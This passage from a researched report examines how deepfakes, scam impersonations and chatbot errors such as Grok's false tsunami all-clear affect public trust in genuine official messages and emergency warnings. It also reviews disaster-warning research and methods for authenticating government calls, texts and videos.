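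Bongo's critics also had a good reason for suspicion apart from the technology. Gabon's constitution requires an election within 60 days if the president is unfit to rule, so the ruling party had a reason to hide his condition. The authorities must have deepened the suspicion when they later censored news sites that had questioned the president's health, including one that had asked whether the video was a deepfake.

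### Netanyahu's proofs of life

The evidence of authenticity is much stronger for Benjamin Netanyahu's videos in March 2026. Rumours of his death were spreading before anyone counted his fingers in them. Tuquero traces the rumours to a false report on 9 March that a missile had killed his brother, and to his absence from a military meeting on 11 March. An AI video that day showed a man resembling him lying on a mound of rubble. The press briefing that followed should have ended the rumours, but users read it as an attempt to cover up his death.

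On 13 March someone circulated a forged post in the name of the prime minister's office. It said that rumours about his status were unconfirmed and that the office was trying to establish contact. The post encouraged people to disbelieve genuine official messages, and scams that impersonate leaders might have a similar effect. However, the forger was evidently not after money, and nobody measured how many people changed their minds because of the post.

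The doubts spread widely. The phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms between 9 and 17 March, a count that presumably includes jokes and denials. Chopra (2026) reported for the news agency AFP, in *What's real anymore?*, that one post about the six fingers had nearly five million views.

*Video Does NOT Show Netanyahu With Six Fingers On His Right Hand* (Thompson, 2026) used the full recording from the government press office to show that the apparent sixth finger was a shadow on Netanyahu's palm. Netanyahu's office said that he was fine (Northeast Herald, 2026). He then released the café video on 15 March, another of him meeting people outdoors on 16 March, and one with the American ambassador on 17 March. Doubters pointed to a ring that seemed to vanish from his finger in the outdoor video, and compared his ears in the ambassador video with old photos.

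Chowdhury (2026), in *Is The Israeli PM Alive?*, had the human-rights organisation WITNESS pass the café video to three independent teams of experts, and all three concluded that it was very likely authentic. The café also posted its own pictures of the visit. But the tools that ordinary users had to hand gave the wrong answers:

- Grok, the chatbot built into X, cited the six fingers on 13 March as a sign of AI, then called the sixth finger a likely optical illusion two days later. It also labelled the café video a deepfake.
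- A Community Note told readers that the genuine outdoor video was fake, because of the ring.
- One detection program rated the café video 96.9% likely to be AI-generated, while others found it genuine.

A receiver who checked before believing, as digital-literacy campaigns recommend, could easily have ended up wrongly distrusting the message. Grok made a similar mistake after an earthquake off Russia in July 2025. Beaty writes that it told users tsunami alerts around the Pacific had ended when they were still in force. It is not known how many people read that answer or stayed on the beach because of it.

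Tal Hagin, an analyst whom Chowdhury interviewed, says that people start from a conclusion and look for flaws to support it. When a fact-check explains one flaw, they move on to the next. Releasing another video therefore does little to persuade them, since every clip contains blurs and shadows. Hagin reasons from base rates, as a careful receiver would, and demands much stronger proof to call a video on an official government account fake than to call a random TikTok clip fake.

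Neither Tuquero nor Chowdhury describes anyone who ignored an order or a warning because of the rumour. The closest thing to a consequence was a vow by Iran's Revolutionary Guard on 15 March to kill Netanyahu if he was still alive, which may have been a taunt. The episode is strong evidence that people doubt genuine messages, but it provides no evidence that the doubt changed what they did.

### Politics, attention and the missing link to scams

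Most of these fakes were made for political purposes or attention rather than fraud. None of the faked officials at Bondi, in Ukraine or in the fighting between India and Pakistan asked for a payment. AAP, the Australian news agency, linked the false claims about the Bondi gunmen's nationality to the rivalry between India and Pakistan. One Indian account with over 460,000 followers stated its aim during the May 2025 conflict: "If the news damages Pakistan — true or false — amplify it."

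Others faked statements to attract clicks. *Fake quotes fuel Bondi Beach attack disinformation* (Elmas, 2025) reports that after the attack, Facebook pages run from Vietnam posted invented quotes, including one in which Senator Pauline Hanson insulted the prime minister. *'Industrial' clickbait disinformation targets Australian politics* (Chen, Romero and Heung) describes such pages as a way to draw readers to websites designed for profit. X also pays some users according to how much engagement their posts attract. These people make money from advertising rather than from their readers, who are misled but lose no money.

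No published evidence links earlier scams that used a leader's face to how the public received that leader's statements in any of these crises. The timing makes a link less likely in some of them. Gabonese critics called Bongo's video a deepfake three years before the earliest British scam videos of politicians that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found. Ukrainians and their supporters had heard about deepfakes of Zelensky from the Ukrainian government. The people who doubted Netanyahu talked about fingers, coffee and a ring, and Tuquero and Chowdhury quote nobody who mentioned an investment advert.

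In Gabon and Israel, doubters could also see why the government might deceive them, to hide the president's illness in Gabon or the prime minister's supposed death in Israel. Scam adverts give people no such reason for suspicion, though they do show that a leader's face is easy to copy. Any effect of the adverts might appear only when people already suspect a cover-up, and case reports written during a crisis cannot detect that. Researchers could have looked for it in Australia in December 2025 by asking a sample of Sydney residents whether they had seen scam adverts with Albanese's face, then showing them his genuine and faked statements about the attack.

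## Whether people act on emergency warnings they doubt

The reports from Bondi, Ukraine and Israel rarely show what people do when a warning arrives, but disaster researchers have studied this for decades. None of their studies seems to have measured what happens when people suspect that a genuine emergency warning comes from an impostor. Their work still helps in judging whether such a suspicion would keep people at home or only make them leave late.

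### The steps between a warning and action

Mileti and Peek (2000), in *The social psychology of public response to warnings*, describe six stages that people go through, whether the danger is a flood, an earthquake or a chemical leak:

1. They hear or read the warning.
2. They understand it, though not always as the sender meant. One person takes a 50% chance as near certainty, while another thinks it means the event is fairly unlikely.
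3. They believe it.
4. They see that the danger applies to them.
5. They decide what to do.
6. They do it.

People also look for confirmation, which warning researchers call "milling", and they go through the stages again with each new piece of information. According to the National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018), a review of American research, milling happens whatever the hazard, the technology or the source of the warning. Even people with no reason to suspect a fake usually check with a neighbour, a relative or the news before they act.

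Doubt about the source arises at the third stage. Mileti and Peek write that people who suspect officials of lying or withholding information may stop believing their later messages. But someone who doubts a warning can keep looking for confirmation instead of dismissing it. Nearly everyone looks for confirmation anyway, so doubt mostly delays action by making that search longer.

People also delay for reasons unrelated to doubt. They wait for their family to gather, fetch children from school, fill the car with petrol and pack. If a town takes two hours to empty after an evacuation order, that total alone does not show how much time people spent wondering whether the order was real.

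Many people never have the chance to doubt an official warning because they don't receive it. A wildfire killed 85 people in and around Paradise, California, on 8 November 2018. *Paradise Revisited* (Graham, 2026) reports that only about a third of the town's residents had registered for the county's alerts, and that up to 60% of the alerts to registered users failed to connect. If 60% failed, only about 13% of residents received one. Many people learned of the fire from neighbours who knocked on their doors. The county has since replaced the system, but in January 2026 the new one had only about a quarter as many registered users as the old one.

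The wording of a warning also affects how long people search for more information. Researchers recommend that every warning name its source, the hazard, the place, the time and what to do. *Content Mapping* (Sutton, Walpole and colleagues) notes that a large majority of American phone alerts leave out at least one of the five. In the experiments reported in *Milling and Public Warnings* (Wood, Mileti and colleagues, 2017), longer messages made people less inclined to search for more information than shorter ones. *The Complete Message is the Best Message* (Sutton, Olson and colleagues, 2025) found that people understood and believed complete alerts in a standard format better than the kind agencies now send. These studies measured what people said they thought or would do, not what they did in a disaster. They suggest that agencies could shorten delay by writing better alerts, even if the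 fear of fakes stayed the same, though fakers could follow the same advice.

Doubt can also make people do more than officials ask. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, more than ten times as many people left as officials had advised to go, and 83% of evacuees cited confusing and conflicting information as a reason. If a fake message contradicts a genuine one during a crisis, some people may stay put, but others may flee when they would be safer indoors.

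### How much earlier false alarms matter

The false-alarm effect is a drop in people's response to warnings after earlier ones proved wrong. Tornadoes are the best-studied case because about three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, in which no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in effect.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned 804 households in places where a tornado or a tornado warning had occurred within the previous month, and asked whether anyone had taken protective action. People were less likely to have acted in counties where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. By a rough calculation from the published coefficients, a ten-percentage-point rise in that share went with 18% lower odds of acting. If 70% of households would otherwise have acted, about 66%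 would act after such a rise.

The households came from only 17 weather events, however, each in one area, so the share of false alarms could take at most 17 values. Any other difference between those areas could have produced the pattern. For example, some of the events were severe tornadoes and two were false alarms, so people in some areas had much more reason to shelter. Residents also did not seem to notice how often warnings were false alarms, so the false alarms probably did not make them complacent. About 65% rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10, although most of the areas had false-alarm ratios above 50%.

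*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) reports four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Neither the share of false alarms in a person's county nor the number of warnings there predicted whether that person had acted on an alert. By a rough calculation from the published odds ratios and p-values, the results are consistent with a fall of at most about 6% in the odds of acting for each ten-point rise in the share of false alarms, a third of what Trainor and colleagues found. But most participants lived in counties with many false alarms, and about 30% lived where every warning in the previous five years had been false. False alarms might have a larger effect where warnings have usually been right. Participants also reported their behaviour from memory, in some cases probably long afterwards.

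For every ten points higher that participants rated the accuracy of alerts, on a scale from 0 to 100, their odds of having acted were 15% to 18% higher. Those who thought false alarms were common were also slightly more likely to have acted, perhaps because people who have sheltered during a false alarm remember it.

When Lim and colleagues asked why people had not acted, participants chose "I did not believe the storm was a threat" about three times as often as "I did not believe the alert was accurate". So most inaction in this case came at the fourth stage, when people judged that the danger did not apply to them. After a false alarm, 55% said they would look for more information before deciding whether to act on the next warning, and 58% said they would be more likely to listen and follow directions. These answers fit the idea that doubt leads people to check warnings more than to reject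 them.

The most worrying evidence comes from casualty records. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes since 1986 and found that they killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms, even after adjusting for the strength and frequency of tornadoes. Trainor and colleagues summarise Simmons and Sutter's work as showing 29% to 40% more deaths and injuries. Casualty records don't show what people thought or did before the tornado hit, so ignored warnings are only one possible reason.

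In a study by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn of the University of Washington, participants trusted and followed weather warnings more when the warnings gave a probability, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). Lim and colleagues report that fewer false alarms made no significant difference to compliance in the same study. Mileti and Peek advise officials to sound certain. Officials can state the odds honestly and still follow this advice by sounding certain about what people should do.

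An agency may lose more trust by missing a real disaster than by raising a false alarm. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* reports that people later judged the 1976–77 evacuation around the Caribbean volcano La Soufrière justified, although no eruption followed. It contrasts this with the lasting criticism of officials who gave no warning before the eruptions of Ontake in Japan in 2014 and Whakaari in New Zealand in 2019. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) recommends that agencies be open with the public to limit scepticism.

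Overall, false alarms probably reduce the response to tornado warnings a little, if at all.

### The Hawaii missile alert

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, phones, televisions and radios across Hawaii carried a warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The warning told people to take shelter and said it was not a drill. An employee of the state's emergency agency had sent it after mistaking a drill for a real attack. The FCC, the US communications regulator, found in its *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* that the agency announced on social media after 13 minutes that the alert was false, but took 38 minutes to send a correction through the alert system. No second person had to approve the alert, and the agency had no plan for sending an all-clear.

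DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues (2019), in *Death was not in the agenda for the day*, surveyed people who were in Hawaii during the false missile alert. Most did not shelter at once but looked for more information in news outlets and on social media and watched what others were doing, and some learned that way that the alert was false. Tulsi Gabbard, then a member of Congress for Hawaii, tweeted that it was a mistake, and 16% of respondents said they saw and shared her tweet, according to the University of Georgia's *Don't panic*. Looking for information first therefore helped spread the correction, but it also delayed action, and a real missile would have left little time to search.

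Murthy, Krishna and colleagues, in *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*, found a similar sequence in 14,530 tweets about the alert. In the first 38 minutes people shared the warning, expressed fear and asked whether the threat was real. Mistrust of the authorities became a theme only after the correction. The study did not limit its searches to people in Hawaii, so some of the doubters may have been elsewhere. But the order suggests that people checked the alert out of ordinary caution and lost confidence in the authorities only when they learned it was false.

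FCC chairman Ajit Pai said that false alerts undermine public confidence and so make the alert system less effective in real emergencies (Los Angeles Times, *Missile alert blunder leaves Hawaiians fearful, skeptical*, 2018). The surveys support him only in part. Some of DeYoung and colleagues' respondents said they no longer trusted their local government to handle emergencies, but they also expected to trust future tsunami warnings more than future missile warnings.

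Qureshi, Glauberman and colleagues (2019) questioned 209 Oahu residents about Hawaii's false missile alert for *Level of Emergency Preparedness Before and After a False Missile Alert*. They found that those whom the alert had made most anxious were more likely to write and practise an emergency plan afterwards. In tweets from 14,830 people in Hawaii, anxiety stayed high for some of them for at least two days, according to UC Irvine's *Tweets show lingering fear after Hawaii's false missile alert*.

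Both surveys relied on whoever agreed to answer, so they cannot show how common any of these reactions were in Hawaii. Nobody checked how the same people responded to the next real warning. People evacuated when a tsunami warning covered the islands in July 2025, but no published count compares their response with responses to tsunami warnings before 2018.

### A mistake by the authority and a fake in its name

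The Hawaii alert was official but wrong, while the video of the Australian police commissioner was fake and its content was also false. Both can make people doubt the next warning. An official mistake gives them reason to doubt the authority's competence, while a fake gives them reason to doubt the security of the channel that carried it, because someone else used the authority's name.

If fake warnings never coincide with real danger, the chance that a warned danger is real is roughly the chance that the warning is genuine multiplied by the chance that a genuine warning is correct. Suppose a quarter of genuine tornado warnings are correct. Someone sure that a warning is genuine should put the chance of a tornado at 25%. If scams lower that confidence to 92%, the chance falls to 23%, as it would if the share of false alarms rose from 75% to 77%.

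If people reacted to doubt about whether a warning is genuine as they do to doubt about whether a forecast is right, the share of households acting would fall from 70% to about 69%, based on the slope that Trainor and colleagues found. Even if the chance that the warning was genuine were 56%, as in the earlier example with equal numbers of genuine and fake messages, about 65% would still act. That slope is the higher of the two estimates, so the true drop could be smaller. But being tricked may anger people more than an honest forecasting error does, and no study has compared the two reactions.

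About 41% of Trainor and colleagues' respondents described a false alarm as a justified warning about an event that did not happen. Another 35% described it as an alert issued without good cause, and some of them mentioned lies. An impostor's warning fits the second description, so officials should not assume that the public will forgive a fake warning as readily as a real one about a tornado that changed course.

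The two kinds of doubt should also spread differently. If people had thought a hacker had broken into the phone-alert system, they would have had equal reason to doubt tsunami and missile alerts. DeYoung and colleagues' respondents doubted missile alerts more, which suggests that they blamed the agency's handling of missile threats. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that Colleen Hanabusa, another member of Congress for Hawaii, said people had no confidence in the system but would believe a missile alert from the military's Pacific command. She was also describing people who had lost faith in one agency's competence but still trusted another official source.

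People often do not know which kind of failure they are seeing. After the correction, one person tweeted at the Hawaii agency, "We all need to know who is behind this". If an agency quickly explains that an employee made a mistake, people have a reason to doubt its procedures, but if it stays silent, they may also suspect a hacker, an enemy or a cover-up. After a break-in such as the hijacking of the Karachi port's account, both kinds of doubt are reasonable, because protecting the channel is part of the authority's job.

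### Low stakes for leaving and slow departures

If ignoring a genuine evacuation order is 50 times as harmful as obeying a fake one, people should leave when the chance that the order is genuine is above about 2%. They seem to wait until they are much more certain than that. In Hawaii, hardly any plausible amount of doubt about an official phone alert would have justified waiting, because a real missile could have killed people and sheltering unnecessarily would have taken half an hour.

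The delay may have been rational, though. After the alert, some people asked on Twitter what shelter there could be from a missile. People who think nothing they do will help have no reason to act on a warning, even if they believe it. The risk to any one person can also be small, as with tornado warnings, which cover much more ground than a tornado hits. If a quarter of warnings are right and each tornado hits one house in 20 in the warned area (an invented figure), the chance for any one house is a little over 1%. Someone who stays on the sofa may fully believe the warning but think the risk to their own house is small.

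People can sometimes check a warning while acting on it. A person can look for confirmation on a phone while sheltering in a basement during a tornado, or pack the car while a relative listens to the radio. Advice to check suspicious messages works badly in a flood only if people think they must check before moving.

People also delay for reasons other than doubt. The National Academies describes households that wait until their children are home or they can take their pets. But in Trainor and colleagues' interviews, the odds of taking any action were less than half as high for households without children as for those with children. Parents may be more likely to act, but later if the family is apart when the warning comes. The odds of acting were also less than half as high for households without an emergency plan as for those with one.

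People with few social ties are more likely to respond late or not at all, perhaps because they have nobody to confirm the warning with. Older people in the Oahu survey were less likely to receive electronic alerts, and more than three-quarters of those who died in the Paradise fire were over 65 or disabled. No study has tested whether people who have lost money to impostors delay longer, but some of them do check messages more. If the mother who shows her family every text that seems to come from a bank did the same with a flood alert, she would be slow to act on it, and slower still if her son were at school.

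### What AI has already changed

No national survey of trust in emergency alerts seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, so nobody knows whether the many recent AI fakes have lowered it. The latest relevant results are in *Wireless emergency alerts* (Bean and Grevstad, 2023), a survey of 1,056 Americans in the days after an August 2021 test of the phone-alert system. A substantial number trusted the system to work properly. More respondents thought the label "National Alert" signalled trustworthy information than thought so of "Presidential Alert", which the FCC had decided to drop. In a divided country, a leader's title on a genuine alert may make some people doubt it.

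An AI chatbot has already given a false answer to someone checking an emergency warning. On 29 July 2025, a powerful earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula set off tsunami warnings around the Pacific, including one issued for Hawaii at 2:43 in the afternoon. The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025) reports that Grok gave a user the false answer that the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center had cancelled Hawaii's warning at 3:23 and that Hawaii was safe. The waves arrived later that evening, and the warning stayed in force until after 10:30. Four minutes after the false answer, Grok correctly answered another user that evacuations were under way.

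Anyone who believed the answer thought that the official agency had given the all-clear, although no impostor was involved. A forged cancellation would have had the same effect. A false all-clear is worse than a false alarm because it gives people a reason to return to the shore during a real danger. According to a news digest on Slashdot, Google's AI summaries also gave inaccurate information about the warnings, although one critic had deliberately prompted the search engine to show a summary. The waves did little damage, and there is no report of anyone hurt because of a chatbot's answer.

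Such errors matter more because people increasingly use chatbots to check what they read. Alex Mahadevan, who teaches media literacy at the Poynter Institute, told Al Jazeera that he trains people to leave a post and look for reliable sources, but that he sees them asking Grok instead. Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds* appeared less than three weeks before the tsunami.

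*AI lies in an emergency* (Cabaero, 2025), a newspaper column from the Philippines, reports that AI-made videos of tsunamis spread online after the earthquake. York University's *AI-generated misinformation can create confusion and hinder responses during emergencies* describes how British Columbia's wildfire service warned residents about viral AI images of fires. Fake footage could make a real warning more persuasive, because people are more likely to act on a warning when they can see signs of the danger themselves. But people who learn that the footage was fake might then doubt the warning as well.

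Officials have begun to use AI too. Snair, Miller and Erwin, in *Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI*, describe tools that help emergency managers write clear alerts for several systems at once, each with its own length limit. They report that managers are often sceptical at first but become more willing to use the tools after trying them. Clearer alerts should shorten milling, the time people spend seeking confirmation before they act, but there is no published evidence yet that AI-written alerts have done so in an emergency.

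### What more capable AI could change

Warnings would be harder to confirm if impostors could hold a live conversation in an official's voice. The fake meeting in Singapore seems to have relied on a recording, and the mayors who spoke to a false Vitali Klitschko became suspicious after he asked strange questions. A system that can clone a voice and answer sensibly would avoid both problems. Someone who doubted a fake evacuation order could ring the number in the message and hear what sounded like their mayor explaining which road to take. No impostor is known to have done this to the public in a disaster, so the effect on evacuations is a forecast.

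AI voices could also help genuine agencies. On the morning of the Paradise fire, three or fewer dispatchers struggled to answer the emergency calls. An official AI line could answer thousands of callers at once in many languages, which would help people confirm a warning sooner. But people who have learned to distrust synthetic voices might hang up, and an impersonator could set up a similar line.

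AI also makes it easy to tailor a fake to one street or one language. Mileti and Peek found that warnings which name a specific location make people see the risk as their own, so a fake that names a reader's street should be more persuasive than one addressed to a whole city. It would also be harder to expose, because fact-checkers might never see a message sent to 200 homes. They found the Bondi fakes because thousands of people shared them. Neighbours who had all received the same fake would confirm it to each other. People whose language the authorities rarely use would have the least genuine information to check a fake against.

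If burglars or a wartime enemy often sent fake evacuation warnings, families might leave home for nothing several times. The evidence on false alarms would then apply to them more directly than to people who have only seen scam adverts. The tornado studies suggest that most families would keep responding, but those studies cover warnings issued in good faith.

AI assistants that relay warnings could have the widest effect, because they can mislead people without an attacker. Grok has given a false all-clear, but the claim that many people will get their warnings only through such summaries is a forecast. A summary can leave out the source, time or place, which are among the details that help people spend less time seeking confirmation. Warnings can also change within minutes, so an assistant without a live feed from the agency may repeat an order that officials have just withdrawn or replaced.

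Newer assistants probably make fewer mistakes than Grok did in July 2025, but even a rare mistake could spread through a neighbourhood. Milling works because neighbours, relatives and broadcasters get their information in different ways, so agreement between them is evidence. If they all use the same assistant, they may agree on the same error. If one gets an answer that evacuations are under way and another that the danger has passed, as happened with Grok within four minutes, they will have conflicting information, as residents near Three Mile Island did, and some will leave while others stay.

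## Ways to prove that an official message is genuine

Neighbours whose AI assistants give them opposite answers need another way to find out what the authority has ordered. Governments, phone companies and technology firms offer methods that check what a message asks for, which channel carried it, or who signed the file. None of these methods shows whether the official is right. Hawaii's false missile alert, for example, would have passed every check on its source because the real agency sent it.

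### Rules about what officials never ask for

The simplest method, which needs no equipment, is for a government to announce that its officials never make certain requests, so anyone who receives one knows that the message is fake. Singapore's rule covers requests for money and bank logins. The Singapore Police Force also tells the public that officials never ask people by email, phone or video call to install apps from unofficial stores, and never transfer a call to the police or another official.

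Many people still lose money to requests that the rule forbids. In the first half of 2026, people in Singapore reported 1,363 scams by impostors posing as government officials and lost S$90.8 million, or about S$66,600 a case, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). In 94.2% of these cases, the first caller claimed to be from a bank, another financial firm or a phone company and then passed the victim to a supposed official. The rule against transferring calls applies only to officials, so even a victim who remembered it might see nothing wrong with the transfer. The supposed official then accused the victim of money laundering and asked for the victim's money to be moved to a "safety account". People who think they are protecting their savings may not recognise this as a request the rule forbids.

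Asia News Network's *At least US$6.6 million lost in Singapore since February to scammers* reports that some victims of false Law Ministry officials realised what had happened only when they checked with the ministry or the police. Case counts can't show how well the rule works, because they include these victims, whom it did not protect, but mostly leave out people who remembered it and hung up.

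The rule also restricts the government, since one genuine official who breaks it makes it useless.

### Helplines

Singapore's 1799 helpline lets the public ask a person whether something is a scam. The National Crime Prevention Council's *1st Anniversary of the 1799 ScamShield Helpline* reports over 128,000 calls and online chats in the year to September 2025, with 500 to 700 calls a day by the end of that period. About 80% of callers wanted to know whether something was a scam, which suggests around 100,000 checks that year.

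Mothership (2025), a Singapore news site, describes a man who withdrew S$40,000 on the instructions of a scammer posing as a central-bank officer. An "undercover officer" was waiting downstairs to collect the money. The man had doubts and called the 1799 helpline, where an agent calmly pointed out the signs of a scam. The call stopped him from handing over the cash, after whatever he knew about the official rule had failed to stop him from withdrawing it.

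A helpline helps only people who already doubt a message and know the number from another source. The council's figures don't include how many of the messages people asked about were genuine. A rising share of genuine messages would be direct evidence that people increasingly doubt real ones.

Between March and August 2026, about 5,000 people also took part in a police exercise in which automated callers imitated scammers, using scripts from real cases. The police have not published any test results. An exercise with only fake calls could teach people to judge everything to be fake, as the image game did in one of the deepfake studies. Mixing in genuine calls, as DeLiema and colleagues did with emails, would reduce that risk.

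### Registered names on text messages

A text message can show a sender's name instead of a number, and if nobody controls who uses which name, a scammer can use the government's. Singapore's telecoms regulator, IMDA, set up a registry of sender names in March 2022, and phone companies block texts that use a registered name without permission. From 31 January 2023, every organisation that sends texts under a name had to register. According to the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, texts from unregistered names were to be labelled "Likely-SCAM" for about six months after that, so genuine organisations that had not registered would have been labelled too.

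IMDA's *Enhanced measures against scam SMS* reports that scams by text message fell by 64% between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022. But the regulator had brought the registry forward because such scams were surging (IMDA, 2022), so the comparison starts near a peak, and some of the fall would probably have happened anyway. Text messages' share of scam reports fell much less, from 10% in 2021 to about 8% in the second quarter of 2022.

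Since July 2024, almost all Singapore government texts, over 100 million a year, have come from one name, gov.sg, so people need to remember only that name instead of one for each agency. Taiwan did something similar in late 2023 with the number 111. Hirdaramani reports in *Inside Singapore's plan to tackle SMS fraud with a single sender ID* that the team behind gov.sg planned surveys to measure its success, but no results seem to be public.

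The single name has two weaknesses:

- The registry covers ordinary text messages only. Apple's iMessage and Google Messages show other kinds of message in the same list, where people can hardly tell them apart. Scammers used this gap to pose as the postal service in more than 120 cases, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directives to Apple and Google* (2025). The police ordered both companies in November 2025 to stop accounts from imitating gov.sg, and both said they would comply. The registry also does not cover texts from ordinary mobile numbers.
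- Some agencies that handle emergencies and military service were exempt at the start, so that the government would still have several channels in a crisis. That is sensible protection against a breakdown. But the campaign also aims to make people warier of every other sender name, so a genuine text from an exempt agency could look fake just when it matters most. The government plans to shorten the list of exceptions.

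### Caller authentication

On 2 November 2026, Singapore's police began making all their calls to the public from a single number, 6000 0999. They are the first agency there to do so, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Know Who's Calling* (2026). *Police calls will soon come from a new 6000-0999 number* (Chee, 2026) explains how the system works. Nobody else in Singapore can call from the number, and phone companies block overseas calls that imitate it. After each call, even an unanswered one, the police send a text from gov.sg, which usually names the officer and gives a number if the officer wants a call back. An impostor would have to fake both the call and the text. During the call, though, the receiver may have only the number to judge by.

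The number is too new for its effect to have been measured, and measuring it will be difficult. Scam cases that began with a phone call had already fallen by 49.1% in the first half of 2026, before the number existed. The available counts are also hard to reconcile. Chee gives at least 3,230 cases of government impersonation for January to September, while the police brief gives 1,363 for January to June. If both counted the same kinds of cases, July to September would have had more cases than the previous six months.

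Singapore plans to give other agencies numbers with the same prefix. MDDI, the country's digital ministry, is also working on caller names and on protocols for authenticating government calls. Major banks there already have a stronger check, a notice that appears in the bank's app at the start of a call, so customers can verify the call through a channel that a scammer does not control.

American phone companies use a system called STIR/SHAKEN. The company where a call starts attaches a digital signature showing how sure the company is that the caller may use that number, and the receiving company checks the signature. The phone may then show a tick or the word "verified". The signature doesn't verify who is speaking, so a fraudster who rents a number can still pass the check.

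TransUnion, a credit-reporting company that sells call authentication, explains that many genuine calls also lose their signatures on the way because older phone networks can't carry them. Its analysis found that only 25% of calls claiming to come from US government numbers had a signature marking them as legitimate, according to Scoop News Group's *Reinventing the Government Call Center for Mission Impact*, a report TransUnion sponsored. The other 75% include both impostors and real agencies. The public does not seem to know this. In a TransUnion survey, 62% said they would not answer an unidentified number even when expecting a government call, because they thought genuine government calls always showed a name.

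### The Veterans Affairs result

The US Department of Veterans Affairs ran the best-known test of showing a caller's name, hiring TransUnion for the project. The published results differ. TransUnion's *How the U.S. Department of Veterans Affairs Built Trust in Outbound Calls* reports that veterans answered 28% more often in the first six months and that one programme needed 47% fewer attempts. Scoop News Group's report gives 20% more answered calls and 35% fewer outgoing calls in one programme.

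The two sets of figures may cover different programmes or periods. One comes from the company that sells the service and the other from a publication it paid for, and neither source describes a comparison group. The project also removed wrong spam labels from nearly 7 million calls, so some veterans may have picked up because their phones had stopped warning them or blocking the call, rather than because the department's name reassured them.

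Twilio, another seller, has similar evidence from Britain, Canada and Germany. Its *Overcoming the Spam Epidemic* reports that in early 2026 people answered 80.6% of calls that showed a company's name, against 65.2% of calls that did not. Twilio compared its customers' calls as they happened, so some of the gap may arise because firms that pay to show their names are also ones whose customers expect their calls.

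No independent trial seems to have tested displayed names on real government calls, although one would be easy to run. An agency could show its name to a random half of the people it already planned to call. If 30% normally answer, about 3,800 people in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 33%. To find out whether a displayed name also helps people tell real calls from fake ones, researchers would have to test how people respond to impostors who show a similar name or none.

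### Government web addresses

Only public bodies can register a web address ending in .gov in the United States, .gov.uk in Britain or .gov.sg in Singapore. The browser shows the address and checks that the site controls it. The padlock beside the address means only that the connection is encrypted, and fake sites have padlocks too.

To use the check, people must read the end of the site's name, just before the first single slash in the address. An address that begins "gov.sg.example.com" belongs to whoever owns example.com. Some governments make this easier with official short links. Singapore's start with go.gov.sg, so the government's name is visible even in a text message.

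Many American towns and counties still use addresses ending in .com or .org, so a genuine page about a flood can fail an address check. Training by DeLiema and colleagues showed that teaching people to check addresses still helps.

### Signed video

Of these methods, only provenance credentials are attached to the video itself. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. A camera, an editing program or a press office attaches a signed record of where the file came from and what changed. A viewer who opens the file in a checking tool can see who signed it and whether anyone has tampered with it. On social media, viewers see this only if the platform keeps and displays the record. Beaty found that few platforms had made much use of these credentials by 2025.

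Credentials show who vouches for a file, not whether its content is true. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, although their employer, Microsoft, helped found the coalition. They also worry that people will come to dismiss genuine recordings that have no credentials. Such recordings are likely to be common, because adding credentials is voluntary, and screenshots and most uploads remove them, as Darapaneni and colleagues note. The Microsoft researchers propose hiding a watermark in the picture that leads back to the original record. They think an ordinary offline camera can't produce a result that deserves high confidence, which is a problem when a minister is filmed in a disaster area with no connection.

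Independent testers found worse problems. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, conclude that the standard does not achieve the security it promises:

- An image from a pilot project run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 and failed it a year later, although nobody had changed the file.
- Nikon withdrew a camera's certificate after someone used the camera to sign an AI image. Afterwards one approved checking tool still called the signature valid and another called it invalid.
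- The testers changed the location recorded in a photo from a Google phone, and an approved tool displayed the false location without noticing.

The Arizona case is the most relevant to official messages, because a genuine government file came to look suspect only because time had passed. A resident who carefully checked it would have reached the wrong conclusion. Google's phone and the January 2026 version of the standard incorporate some of the researchers' suggestions, but the April version addresses none of their remaining concerns. The researchers advise against relying on credentials for journalism or legal evidence yet.

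Attackers can also exploit the checks. Young and colleagues describe "reversal" attacks, which make authentic recordings look synthetic and synthetic ones look authentic. Someone who wanted residents to ignore a genuine warning could try to get the real video labelled as AI, without making a deepfake. Microsoft's team therefore recommends that checking tools show the public only results that deserve high confidence. No published trial seems to have tested whether credentials help people judge their own government's videos.

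### Emergency channels

Cell broadcast sends one message to every phone in range of chosen masts. Nobody has to sign up, whereas only a third of residents in Paradise had registered for the county's alerts. Each mast sends the message once for everyone, so thousands of phones can receive it together without clogging the network. The phone makes a special sound and shows the alert in a separate window from ordinary texts. The United States, Japan, Britain and many EU countries use the method.

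In the United States, an authorised agency writes an emergency alert and signs it digitally. A federal system checks the signature and passes the alert to phone companies and broadcasters. The recipient never sees the signature, and the phone generally does not check one. It treats the alert as genuine because it came over the mobile network. Sending a fake alert this way is much harder than posting a fake message on social media, but still possible.

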